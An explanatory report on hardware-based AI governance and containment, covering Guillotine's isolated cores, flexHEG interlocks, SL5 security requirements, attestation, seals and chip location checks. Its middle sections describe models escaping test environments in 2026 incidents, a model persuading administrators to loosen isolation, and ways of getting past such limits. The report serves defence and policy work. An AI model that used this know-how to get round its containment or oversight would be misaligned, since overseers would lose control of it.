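A regulator who knows which model is running on which chips still doesn't know what the system can do, because the same model on the same GPU might have an open internet connection in one building and none in another. Calling a system "restricted" usually means that there are specific things it cannot do. For a containment test, the restrictions might be that the model cannot load new code, start a copy of itself elsewhere, or send data to any machine except one test server. For a treaty, they might be that no more than a certain number of chips can work together, or that a chip cannot run without a current licence.

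Each item also has to specify whom it restricts. A locked cabinet keeps a technician away from the network sockets, but not the operator, who has the key. Each item also states what cannot be done, whereas an attestation report lists what is present, such as a firmware version or a setting. Someone still has to work out that a machine with those components and settings cannot do the forbidden thing.

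### Four places to put a limit

In the earlier example of the server with two network ports, the rules forbid any use of port B. The owner could block the port with an operating system rule, turn it off in the firmware, install a network card with only one port, or pull out the cable.

| Where the limit is | Who can lift it | Evidence that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Software | The operator's administrators, or a model or intruder that takes over the operating system | A signed measurement of the operating system and its network settings, though this can miss later changes in memory |
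| Firmware | For a menu setting, anyone who can open the menu. For a limit in signed firmware, the manufacturer or someone who gets past the signature check | A signed measurement of the firmware and its settings, with a reference value that does not come from the operator |
| Circuitry | Nobody can add missing circuits to a finished chip, but the operator can install a different chip | The manufacturer's design documents, an independent examination of sample chips, and a certificate that identifies the chip |
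| Physical absence | Anyone who can enter the room, including a technician acting on a model's advice | Inspection, seals, cameras and a record of who entered |

A missing cable is the hardest of these limits for a model to bypass, because no program can plug one in, but the easiest for an operator, who only needs a cable. Ranking the four limits by strength therefore makes little sense without saying who might want to remove them.

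*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) compares ways to restrict AI chips. Software limits are the quickest to deploy. With a trusted execution environment, software can also produce a credible record of the work a chip has done, but the developer can still run other software without the limits. Firmware limits are harder to avoid if the chip has secure boot.

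Some chips also have rollback protection, which rejects any firmware version below a number held in secure memory. This should help when a manufacturer signs a faulty version by mistake, as Nvidia did with the driver that lifted its mining limit. But a chip rejects the faulty version only after installing an update that raises the number, and an operator who prefers the faulty version has no reason to install one. Petrie and Aarne report that someone with physical access who interferes with a chip's power supply at the right moment may also get an unprotected device to accept firmware with an invalid signature.

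### Guillotine

Mickens and colleagues designed Guillotine to confine a model that probes its environment for a way to escape. On an ordinary server, a hypervisor and its virtual machines run in turn on the same processor cores, the units that carry out instructions, and share the fast memory beside them. A program in a virtual machine can sometimes detect what the hypervisor is doing by timing how these shared parts respond.

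Guillotine would have two sets of cores. Model cores run the model's code, and hypervisor cores run the hypervisor, the software that supervises the model. No wire connects the model cores to the hypervisor's memory, so the model couldn't read or change the hypervisor even if it took over all the software on its own cores. The hypervisor cores, however, can pause a model core, read and alter its memory, run it one instruction at a time, or switch it off. They can also lock the model's memory so that the model cannot add new code.

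The model has no direct access to devices, and this includes GPUs as well as disks and network cards. It has to make each request in three steps:

1. The model core writes the request into a small area of memory that both sides can reach, and signals a hypervisor core.
2. The hypervisor core examines the request. If the request is reasonable and the model has permission to use that device, the hypervisor core passes it on.
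3. The hypervisor core puts the device's answer in the shared memory and signals the model core.

The supervisor can record everything that passes through it. A model could not directly use a hidden network port, because the cores it runs on have no electrical path to any network card. However, the supervisor's list of ports might be false, so this arrangement protects against the model much better than against a supplier.

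Before anyone loads a model, a control terminal uses remote attestation to check that the chips are genuine and are running an approved supervisor. Mickens and colleagues also want regulators to be able to request attestation from a live system over a network, and to visit in person. Inspectors would look for signs of tampering, test that the emergency shutdown equipment works, and search for added hardware. The search is necessary because adding a network card may not change the original chips or their attestation reports.

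The system has six levels of isolation. At the standard level, the model can use every device it has permission for. Probation limits its inputs or outputs, or adds logging. At the severed level, the model loses all its devices but stays switched on for study. The offline level powers down every core and physically disconnects the network and power cables. The two most drastic levels are decapitation, which damages the cables so that they must be replaced, and immolation, which destroys the equipment by fire, flooding or other means.

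Seven administrators control these levels. Moving to a less restrictive level takes five votes and moving to a more restrictive one takes three, so a model would have to persuade five administrators to loosen its restrictions. The supervisor can tighten the isolation without a vote but cannot loosen it. The supervisor and the control terminal exchange regular signals, and the system goes offline if either stops receiving them.

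To check containment, the checker would need a valid attestation that the machine is a genuine Guillotine, along with signed evidence of its current isolation level and list of permitted devices. The attestation alone would not be enough because the model may have permission to use the internet at the standard isolation level.

Guillotine is a proposal, and Mickens and colleagues report no prototype or speed measurements. Speed could be a serious problem. In the tests on Blackwell GPUs, encrypting the traffic between CPU and GPU cut the speed of unmodified software by more than a third, and Guillotine's supervisor would also have to examine each request. The design also relies on a detector that recognises when a model is misbehaving. Mickens and colleagues suggest some possible methods but leave the detector's design to others. The separation of the cores does not depend on the detector,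 and seems the most useful part even if nobody builds the rest.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

In Guillotine, the operator's administrators control the switches, so the design gives little assurance to a foreign government that suspects the operator. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design for this situation, called flexHEG. It adds a guarantee processor to an AI chip, a small separate computer that observes what the chip is doing and checks it against a set of rules. A secure enclosure around both protects them from physical interference.

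A guarantee processor in a spare slot could measure the AI chip's activity, but the processor could not stop the chip, and an operator might feed it false readings. Petrie and Aarne therefore favour an interlock, a component on the only path by which data and instructions enter or leave the enclosure. The interlock can block traffic as well as observe it, and it works even if the AI chip's inner workings can't be trusted.

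The designers' method for forming a cluster shows how an interlock could enforce a limit on the number of chips that work together:

1. The operator declares which chips will exchange data.
2. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of the chips it will send data to. In a stricter version, it asks an outside authority for permission and receives the keys only if the authority agrees.
3. Each guarantee processor creates a key for encrypting its chip's output, and sends it only to the approved chips.
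4. The approved chips use the key to decrypt the data they receive.

An operator could still run a cable to an extra chip, but that chip would receive only unreadable data. The limit would depend on the keys and the enclosure rather than the cables, which are much easier to change.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that this encryption takes about 75 operations per byte. An H100 can do about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations per second, and its link to the wider network carries up to 128 billion bytes per second. Encrypting that traffic would take 128 × 10⁹ × 75 = 9.6 × 10¹² operations per second, or about 0.5 percent of the chip's capacity. The same calculation gives about 3 percent for the NVLink connections between GPUs and about 11 percent for all traffic between the GPU and its memory. These figures are rough, and dedicated circuits could do the work more efficiently.

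The cheapest place for an interlock is therefore the network card. It is also the easiest place to install one, because an operator can often replace a network card with another manufacturer's without Nvidia's help. But an interlock there would miss data that GPUs in the same server exchange over NVLink. It could limit how many servers work together, but would provide less information about the work inside each one.

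The enclosure can be tamper-evident or tamper-responsive. A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector that someone has opened it. Petrie and Aarne consider this sufficient for checking what a chip has already done, as long as inspectors can visit. A promise about future use requires a tamper-responsive enclosure, because an operator who no longer minds getting caught could open a tamper-evident one, remove the limit and keep using the chip. A tamper-responsive enclosure must detect the opening and permanently disable the chip before the operator can remove the limit, for example by sending a damaging voltage through the chip.

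Such an enclosure is hard to build around an AI chip, which can give off 1,200 watts of heat. Air or liquid has to carry the heat out without leaving a gap for tools. An enclosure around many chips is easier to design, but one of the chips will eventually need repair, and nobody should be able to open the enclosure. In 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four security devices on sale with the highest rating under the American FIPS 140 standard. They knew of no public account of a break-in to any of these devices, but they thought a government could probably defeat the best enclosures available. They could not estimate the cost of each break-in, which matters because an operator who wants a large cluster would have to break into thousands of enclosures.

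The rules can be changed through updates, so whoever controls the updates can lift the limit. Petrie and colleagues do not settle who should control them; the options range from the chip's owner to a group of governments voting together. They suggest that a chip might have to install an update every three months or stop working. This would prevent operators from continuing to run old firmware, but it would also let whoever signs the updates shut down another country's chips by withholding updates.

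Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the design is feasible, though they expect early versions to compromise on security and the complexity of the rules. A simple prototype measures a chip's power use, but it is far from an interlock in a sealed enclosure. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment to be possible by 2027. But they estimated that a version built into the AI chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, with one to four years to change the leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones. A retrofit to existing chips would be faster, but an attacker could undo it more easily.

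FlexHEG would do less to contain a model. The interlock could stop a GPU from sending readable data to an unapproved chip, but a model normally acts on the outside world through tools on the CPU's side of the server. If the operator has given the model a web browser, the interlock may be unable to distinguish an instruction to open a page from any other permitted output.

### The SL5 requirements

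In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft of requirements for AI developers that want to keep their model weights from foreign intelligence services. The team works for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that consults security staff from AI companies and data centres. "SL5" stands for Security Level 5, a term from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. It describes protection that could plausibly defeat an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

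The draft has these main requirements for AI accelerators, which include GPUs, in the areas that hold the most sensitive weights:

| Requirement | What it should prevent |
|---|---|
| Each accelerator has its own protected identity key, supports remote attestation, and authenticates other accelerators without relying on the server | A false or altered chip joining the cluster |
| The accelerator decides which parts of its memory the server can read | Someone with full control of the server copying the weights |
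| The accelerator encrypts its links to other chips | Someone reading data from the connections |
| The accelerator runs only signed firmware and signed programs | Unapproved code |
| Tamper protection covers the computing circuits and memory as well as the key store | Someone reading unencrypted data inside the device |

Attestation can show that a chip has loaded the firmware responsible for these protections. Thiergart and colleagues also want the buyer to test a sample of chips before accepting a delivery. The buyer would check that the server cannot read protected memory, that the attestation is valid, and that the chip refuses unsigned firmware. A failed attempt at a forbidden action is direct evidence of a restriction, but the tests cover only the sampled chips and the methods the tester thought of. Their draft therefore adds physical inspections, including X-rays and electrical tests,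 before first use and at intervals afterwards.

Current products fall short of the draft's requirements. According to Thiergart and colleagues, memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a trusted execution environment in the CPU, while the draft requires the accelerator to control it. Manufacturers also exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist. Signatures approve programs one at a time, so an intruder might still combine several approved operations to get data out. The draft suggests having firmware accept only approved sequences, or bundling the operations into larger programs that are checked as a whole, but it lists the feasibility of both as an open question. It also warns buyers to approach manufacturers early, because nobody can add these features once the chip's design is final.

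Some of the strongest restrictions in the draft are outside the chip. The SL5 network has no connection to external networks. Within it, the weights stay in smaller areas called weight enclaves, and hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave. Suppose a model's weights take one terabyte and the limit is 10 kilobytes per second. Copying the weights out would take 10¹² ÷ 10⁴ = 10⁸ seconds, or about three years. The same connection could carry roughly 2,500 tokens of English text per second, at about four bytes each. If the operator needed a limit 100 times higher, a thief could copy the weights in about 12 days.

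The draft doesn't set a figure for the rate limit, which works only if the weights are much larger than the output the operator needs. Its advantage is that nobody has to recognise the theft, because it slows disguised or encrypted data as much as an obvious copy of the weights. It doesn't stop short messages, and a few hundred bytes can be enough to start an attack on another computer. The draft relies on the lack of outside connections to keep such a message from reaching the internet.

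Thiergart and colleagues consider the possibility that an advanced model might communicate by varying a computer's electromagnetic emissions. They require the most sensitive systems to be housed in shielded racks that weaken signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billion-fold reduction in power. They offer no evidence that a model has ever communicated this way. The shielding also protects against ordinary eavesdropping, which is a better-established reason to buy it.

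The draft is weaker on independent confirmation, because the organisation's own security chief or a site security manager approves the facility. The drafters ask whether this self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government approval. A developer protecting its own property has good reason to assess its security honestly, but an outside regulator would need someone else to check. The draft also contains no measures aimed specifically at a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, although the drafters expect many of the defences against spies to help.

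### How much of this is ready

Most of these designs depend on chips that nobody can buy yet. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms. Seven monitor how people use computing power, six verify claims about it and seven enforce rules. A mechanism can have different ratings for its easier and harder versions. The table gives the main examples:

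| Readiness | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud providers' usage records, rough monitoring of electricity use, physical inspection, export controls, and cloud providers refusing service |
| Near term | Chip registries, software that estimates a chip's location from signal delays, and remote attestation based on commercial products |
| Needs research and development | Counting computations on the chip, proof of how a developer trained a model, flexHEG, hardware off-switches, and attestation that can resist a government with physical access |
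| Speculative | Training runs that need cryptographic approval from several parties, and chips with built-in limits on networking |

Ansari finds that the mechanisms an international treaty would need most are the least mature. A national regulator can begin with company records and its legal power over cloud providers. A country that suspects a rival cannot rely on the rival's records, so it needs evidence from the hardware, and most of the unfinished work is on the mechanisms that would provide it. Physical inspection is an important exception. Ansari counts it among the core tools for a treaty and rates it as deployable now, but inspectors cannot be at every site all the time.

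The delay matters because governments have a practical way to insist on new features while only a few companies make advanced chips. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Work that began in April 2026, when the paper appeared, would finish between late 2031 and spring 2034. He estimates that the concentration of manufacturers will end in about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions and 2036 on optimistic ones. These dates are much less certain than the engineering estimates because they depend on how fast China builds its own chip industry and whether developers can train large models across scattered sites.

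Ansari based the readiness ratings on his own reading of published work, without a panel of experts, and secret work may be further ahead. One of his reasons for placing attestation of AI workloads in the research category already looks dated. He writes that confidential computing on GPUs does not yet support several GPUs at once, but Nvidia's Protected PCIe mode covers eight Hopper GPUs, and researchers have tested eight Blackwell GPUs with the protections on. The rating may still be right for the largest training runs, which use thousands of chips.

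Ansari's technical doubts about off-switches are more persuasive. One design would scatter 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each able to stop part of the chip if its licence expires. Each block would have about 40,000 transistors, for a total of 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors are too few for a block that also needs protection against someone who measures or disturbs it physically. Security chips in payment cards need extra circuits for the same purpose.

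He also argues that the hardware doesn't have to be impossible to break. For companies and other private groups, breaking it only has to cost more than obeying the rules, while tampering by governments has to leave traces that an inspector can find. A government laboratory might alter one chip, but altering thousands individually would be very expensive. This argument is sensible for a treaty about large clusters, but much less reassuring for a containment test, where a single unrestricted server could cause harm.

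### Misconfigured servers and the incidents of 2026

The incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 are a useful test of these ideas, because Anthropic's models reached the internet through a misconfigured test environment and OpenAI's models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them.

Suppose the misconfigured machine had been able to attest to its software and network settings. Its chips would have reported truthfully that internet access was on. The result would then have depended on the policy that the verifier used:

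- If the policy covered only the firmware and operating system, the machine would have passed.
- If someone had copied the reference values from this same machine, it would also have passed. The mistake would have become the standard, and a correctly configured machine would have failed.
- If the policy required internet access to be off, the machine would have failed and the developer could have stopped the test.

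Attestation helps only in the last case, and somebody must first specify the right configuration. Specifying it is harder when one company supplies the model and another sets up the test, since each may assume that the other has dealt with the network. Attestation could be valuable here because the developer could check a partner's machine without relying on the partner's word, but the two companies would first have to agree on which connections to permit.

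The policy should list what the machine may connect to and reject everything else. A connection that nobody foresaw then fails the check, provided that the machine measures its network settings, whereas a list of forbidden connections would require whoever writes the policy to foresee every mistake. Thiergart and colleagues apply the same rule to software in the weight enclaves, where only software on an approved list runs.

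The server's report doesn't include the settings of other network equipment, such as a router, so a correctly configured server might still reach the internet through a misconfigured router. To rule this out, the developer would also need evidence about the router or a test of the connection.

Attestation is less promising when a model gets round its controls. The approved isolation software may contain a flaw, and the software's measurements could still match after the model had exploited it. A limit that does not depend on that software would help more. Guillotine's separate cores would make it harder for a model to take over its supervisor, but the supervisor would still pass on requests to any service the model was allowed to use. If that service had a flaw or its own route to the internet, the model might get out through it.

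An isolated network also blocks that route, as long as every machine the model can reach is inside it. The developer has to copy in all the software and practice targets that a test needs, which takes time and may make the test less realistic. Isolation is probably worth these drawbacks when testing how well a model can attack computers. An inspector can confirm the isolation by tracing the cables and looking for wireless equipment, but has to repeat the check whenever someone has had access to the room.

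## Where the components came from and where they are now

An inspector can trace every cable in a room and still be looking at the wrong machine, or at the right machine with a different network card. Attestation doesn't rule this out, because a TPM signs measurements of code and settings, not a history of the parts. Fedorkow and colleagues also left location out of their attestation design. A regulator therefore needs a record of who made, handled and assembled each component, known as its provenance, and a way to find out where the machine is now.

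### Signed lists of parts

A delivery note lists a server's parts, but anyone can print one. A platform certificate is a list of parts that the manufacturer signs and ties to one particular machine. The Trusted Computing Group defined the format for these certificates. They build up a chain of signed statements:

1. The maker of the TPM puts a secret key in the chip and signs a certificate for it.
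2. The server's manufacturer assembles the machine and lists its main parts, such as processors, memory modules, disks and network cards, with the maker, model and serial number of each.
3. The manufacturer adds a reference to the TPM's certificate and signs the whole list.
4. A reseller or repairer who later changes a part signs a further certificate that records the change.
5. On delivery, the buyer's program checks the signatures and asks the TPM to prove that it holds the right key. It then compares the list with the parts it finds in the machine.
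6. The buyer repeats the comparison while the machine is in use.

Each signer vouches only for its own step. If a reseller opens the machine and signs nothing, the chain of signatures has a gap, and the buyer finds out only if the parts no longer match the signed records.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) shows how to do this in *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (SP 1800-34, 2022). NIST worked with manufacturers including Dell, HP and Intel, and used their laptops and servers. The manufacturer creates the evidence, and the buyer checks it on delivery and keeps checking it during use. The project is good evidence that the method works on ordinary commercial machines, but it did not test the method against skilled forgers.

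A platform certificate would help with the earlier example of a server whose firmware hides port B. The software check missed port B because it had no independent record of how many ports the machine should have. If the manufacturer's signed list includes both ports but the operating system reports only one, someone has to explain the mismatch. The certificate would not help if the operator added port B after delivery and hid it, because the list and the operating system would both show one port.

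| Change made after the manufacturer signed the list | Does the comparison catch it? |
|---|---|
| A memory module or disk with a different serial number | Yes |
| An extra network card that reports itself normally | Yes, if the program flags parts that are not on the list |
| A different motherboard with its own TPM | Yes, because the new TPM does not hold the expected key |
| A counterfeit part that reports the original's serial number | No, unless the genuine part has a secret key of its own |
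| Altered firmware on a genuine part | Not from the list alone, though a measurement of that firmware might |
| A part that reports nothing, such as a device fitted inside a cable | No |

The misses all happen because a serial number is only text, which the buyer's program usually reads through the same firmware and operating system as any other software inventory. The sellers of counterfeit graphics cards exploited the same weakness when they made an old card report a newer one's name. A secret key inside the part is much better evidence, because someone who copies the serial number does not get the key. Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs and some disks have such keys, but memory modules and cables generally do not.

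The method also depends on the first signature. NIST's guide leaves out manufacturing steps that a customer cannot verify, so a platform certificate would list a part altered in the factory as normal.

### Seals and later inspections

A comparison made on delivery is out of date once someone opens the machine. Seals are meant to reveal whether that has happened between inspections. Each seal typically has its own number, and the inspector photographs it for the record. If the seal is later broken or different, someone may have opened the case. An intact seal is weaker evidence that the case stayed closed, because a skilled person may be able to open it and restore or copy the seal.

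Repairs are the main practical difficulty. Large AI clusters have thousands of servers, and technicians regularly open them to replace failed parts. If nobody records why each seal was broken, an inspector will find many seals broken for repairs, and an operator who broke one to tamper with the hardware can claim that it was a repair too. Every repair therefore needs a new entry in the chain-of-custody record that identifies the old part, the new part and the new seal.

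Inspectors can rarely open every machine, so they take a sample. Suppose an operator has altered 10 of 1,000 servers and an inspector picks 100 at random. The chance of missing all ten is about 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent, so the chance of finding at least one is about 65 percent. If the operator has altered only one server, the chance falls to 10 percent. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to catch tampering with many machines, such as hidden network cards across a whole cluster, but a poor way to catch a single altered machine in a containment test.

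### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Private Cloud Compute, Apple's service for AI requests, is one of the most complete public examples of these checks on AI servers. Apple wants to assure users that nobody else, including its own staff, can read the personal data they send. The company assumes that an attacker may have physical access to a server and enough skill to defeat some of its protections.

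Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the announcement of the service in 2024, describes how a server gets permission to receive data:

1. At the factory, Apple makes an inventory of the server's components and takes high-resolution images of them.
2. Apple seals the server and activates its tamper switch, a device meant to react if someone opens the case.
3. When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams check it again and compare data from independent sources.
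4. An outside observer with no affiliation to Apple monitors the process.
5. Apple issues a certificate for the server's keys, which depend on a secret in the server's own chip.
6. A user's phone or computer refuses to send data to any server whose certificate it can't validate.

The imaging addresses a weakness of platform certificates. Software may never detect a small chip soldered to the board, but someone can find it by comparing a picture of the board with one of a correct board. The last step matters just as much, because a server that fails the checks is automatically denied a certificate, and without one it gets no data.

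Apple accepts that a small, sophisticated attack might still succeed, so it also tries to limit what an attacker gains from one compromised server. A request carries no information that identifies the user, and an outside company's relay hides the device's network address. The device encrypts each request so that only a few servers can read it. An attacker who controlled one server would therefore see only a small share of the requests and couldn't choose whose. These measures suit a privacy service but do little to contain a model, because one altered server may be enough for it to escape.

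The accounting firm EY examined part of this system and concluded, in an opinion published in June 2026, that Apple's controls over the preparation of new servers were effective from May 2025 to April 2026. The opinion provides "reasonable assurance", which in auditing means a high but not absolute level of confidence.

Apple says in the same document that it keeps the signing keys offline and uses them in a formal ceremony, which may cover thousands of servers at once. People from three Apple teams have to take part. A program runs five checks on each server, and a server that fails any of them gets no certificate. The program also compares the server's software measurements with Apple's public log. Anyone who doubts a result can rerun a single check on a single server, or repeat it by hand. Another control looks for certificates issued outside a ceremony.

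Much of the physical evidence still depends on Apple's word:

| Part of the system | Apple's claim | EY's published report |
|---|---|---|
| Images, seals and tamper switches | Apple described them in 2024 | Does not mention them |
| Outside observer | Apple described the role in 2024 | Does not mention it |
| Five checks and the three-team ceremony | Apple describes them | Within the controls that EY examined, though the text does not list the five checks |
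| Record of custody over a server's whole life | Apple lists it as a requirement | Within the examination |
| Physical security at rented data centres | Apple expects the landlords to provide it | EY excluded it |
| Google Cloud hardware | Apple announced it in June 2026 | The audit period had already ended |

The exclusion of rented data centres matters because physical attacks happen where the servers are. Apple rents space from Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC. It expects them to approve and review access and to keep camera images for 90 days, and it reads their own audit reports once a year. EY did not check whether the three companies do any of this. It also says that such controls may not stop persistent, well-resourced attackers. EY wrote the report for Apple, Apple's business customers and security researchers in one of Apple's programmes, and states that other readers may not rely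 on it.

An AI regulator could copy the process but not the division of roles, because all three teams work for the same company. Dividing the work among them makes it harder for one dishonest employee to approve a bad server, but a regulator that suspects the company itself would need to appoint the observer or hold one of the keys required for signing.

### The hardware ledger on Google Cloud

Private Cloud Compute originally ran on servers that Apple designed around its own chips. In June 2026, Apple extended it to Google's data centres. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the servers there use Intel processors with TDX, Nvidia GPUs in confidential mode and Google's Titan security chip. This setup is closer to that of most AI developers, whose machines contain chips and firmware from several companies.

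Apple states that it keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the service. As with a transparency log, people can add entries but can't secretly change or remove old ones. Someone who slipped an extra server into the fleet would have to either leave it off the ledger, where an auditor could notice the omission, or enter it and create a permanent record. The ledger doesn't prevent false entries, so its value depends on how carefully someone examined each server before entering it.

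Apple also requires at least two roots of trust, from independent vendors, for any component that could leak users' data if compromised. This addresses CENSUS's concern that Intel could sign an altered quote, because the other vendor's chip would also have to attest to the software. If each root had a 1 in 100 chance of failing and the failures were unrelated, the chance of both failing would be 1 in 10,000.

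The failures of the two chips may well be related, though, because someone who can open a server may be able to reach both. Google also makes the Titan chip and operates the data centre, so if Titan is one of the two roots, a customer who distrusts Google has only one independent vendor left. The requirement is still a clear improvement on relying on a single manufacturer.

All of this is Apple's own account. The company said it would phase in the complete protections during a preview over summer 2026. It also promised to publish its software for inspection and give researchers access to working servers.

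### Location from signal delay

A complete set of signed records can describe a server accurately up to the day it leaves the seller, but governments that restrict exports of AI chips also need to know where the chips are afterwards. GPS is a poor tool for this. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that GPS signals often cannot get through data centre walls and can be forged.

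The leading alternative measures how long a chip takes to answer. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so

maximum distance = 200,000 km/s × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way. The chip is therefore within 200,000 km/s × 0.005 s = 1,000 km of the landmark. It may be much closer, because cables do not run in straight lines and network equipment adds delay. Several landmarks give several circles, and the chip must be where they all overlap.

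An operator can easily make a chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it look closer without a faster signal. The landmark can therefore send many messages and keep the shortest reply time. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300,000 kilometres per second, faster than light in fibre. A regulator who suspects a radio link should use that speed, which increases the maximum distance for a 10-millisecond reply to about 1,500 kilometres.

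The method works best when the landmark is far from the place to be ruled out. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a signal in fibre needs at least 26 milliseconds for the round trip. A chip that answers a landmark in Singapore within 10 milliseconds cannot be in Shenzhen. Hanoi is only about 140 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a chip would have to answer a landmark there within 1.4 milliseconds to rule out China. That leaves little time for network equipment to pass on the signal or for the chip to produce its reply.

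The chip has to sign the reply, because otherwise the operator could install a cheap computer in Singapore to answer the messages while the GPU worked in Shenzhen. The landmark therefore sends a fresh nonce, and the chip signs it with its attestation key. The computer in Singapore could still forward the nonce to Shenzhen, but the answer would then take at least 26 milliseconds to come back. Signing time also increases the calculated distance limit, by 400 kilometres if signing takes 4 milliseconds. The method also fails if someone extracts the key and signs replies elsewhere, which is why Tee and Happel propose recognising the hardware itself in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*.

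A chip can respond to a check only when it has power and a network connection. A chip that doesn't respond may be in a warehouse, in a smuggler's crate, broken, or in a data centre that has disconnected from the internet. A regulator can require a response every few weeks and investigate chips that miss the deadline, but a missed response alone does not show where a chip is. This is a problem for AI safety because the safest place to test a dangerous model is a machine without an outside connection. A site that tests models this way would need inspectors, or a temporary connection that the developer would rather not make.

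Cost does not seem to be a serious obstacle to verifying chip location, since even the highest estimate is small beside the value of the chips. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives a higher estimate from the same institute of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, based on 100 to 500 new landmark servers at roughly $25,000 each. Transformer also reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100 with servers rented from Google, so new landmarks may not be necessary.

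### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

The company that designs a chip often doesn't know who has it. Other companies usually build Nvidia's chips into servers and sell them (Marketplace, 2025). Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Marketplace that a server company may believe its buyer is legitimate when the buyer is in fact in China. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Transformer that shell companies import GPUs legally into a third country, relabel them and ship them on. The amounts range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000 at a time.

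Nvidia now has a tool that could fill part of this gap. Announced in December 2025, it is an optional service that customers install themselves to monitor the use and health of their GPUs. It became generally available in 2026 under the name Fleet Intelligence. According to Nvidia, a small program on each server sends data to an Nvidia cloud service, which can also have GPUs sign reports and compare the measurements with Nvidia's reference values. The tool estimates a GPU's location from the communication delay between the GPU and Nvidia's servers. PC Guide, relaying a Reuters report, describes this as about as accurate as estimating location from an internet address. That is usually enough to identify the country, but it is weak evidence of location if the operator is trying to deceive.

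On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI computing to use the tool. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the requirement covers only some of these companies, and that the tool would verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Commerce Department. Nvidia said that more than 100,000 GPUs were already covered and promised to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery.

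The requirement gives Nvidia something it did not have when the tool was optional, which is a reason to investigate a customer whose chips stop reporting. Its strength depends on several details:

- According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the rule or what happens to a customer that ignores it.
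- daily.dev, summarising Nvidia's description from May 2026, notes that the signed integrity check works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. If that is still true, the tool lacks the same evidence about the older H100, even though the H100 can sign reports.
- The program runs on the customer's server. A signed reply protects the chip's identity, but other data, such as a count of the GPUs in a machine, passes through software that the customer controls.
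- A buyer who never appears on Nvidia's list of customers has no reason to install the tool.

A registry could help with the last problem. If every seller had to record who received each GPU, a regulator could identify which of the GPUs sold don't respond and look for them. IAPS recommends combining delay measurements with a central registry for similar reasons.

Some customers seem willing to cooperate. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with a base in Malaysia, said his company would install the tool if it helped customers get approval. He also worried that new US export rules would slow business with honest buyers.

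### What a site visit can confirm

Site visits can reach chips that do not respond, but a visit shows only what the inspector could identify in the building that day. In December 2025, Nvidia told Tom's Hardware (*Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*, 2025) that it had repeatedly visited the sites of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys its chips, and found the GPUs where they were supposed to be. Infobae reported in November 2026 that Megaspeed was under criminal investigation in the United States over alleged smuggling to China. Megaspeed says it complies with export laws and will cooperate. The investigation does not prove smuggling, and Nvidia's findings may have been accurate.

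An operator can fool an inspector who only reads labels or counts boxes by relabelling servers or leaving the right chips out of the boxes. It would be better to power up each GPU, have it sign a fresh nonce on the spot, and compare the signed identities with the sales records. This would expose a cheap chip in an expensive chip's case. An operator with two sites could still move the same GPUs from one to the other between visits, so inspectors would need to visit both on the same day or seal the servers at the first.

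A chip's location also does not reveal who is using it. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats a chip's location, user and use as three separate things to verify. A company in China can rent a GPU in Malaysia over the internet, and every location check on that GPU will pass. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department responded with rules that require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil.

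### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would turn location checks from a company policy into US law. Members of both parties introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the Commerce Department would have to require location verification for advanced AI chips, and chip manufacturers would have to report credible information that chips had been diverted.

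The bill leaves open how to verify a location. Infobae lists three permitted methods: site inspections, sworn statements by companies, and signals from the chip. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, notes that on-site audits would suit data centres with no outside connection. The bill also does not require an off-switch. The group's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a passage saying that the bill must not be read as requiring anything that would hinder a chip's operation.

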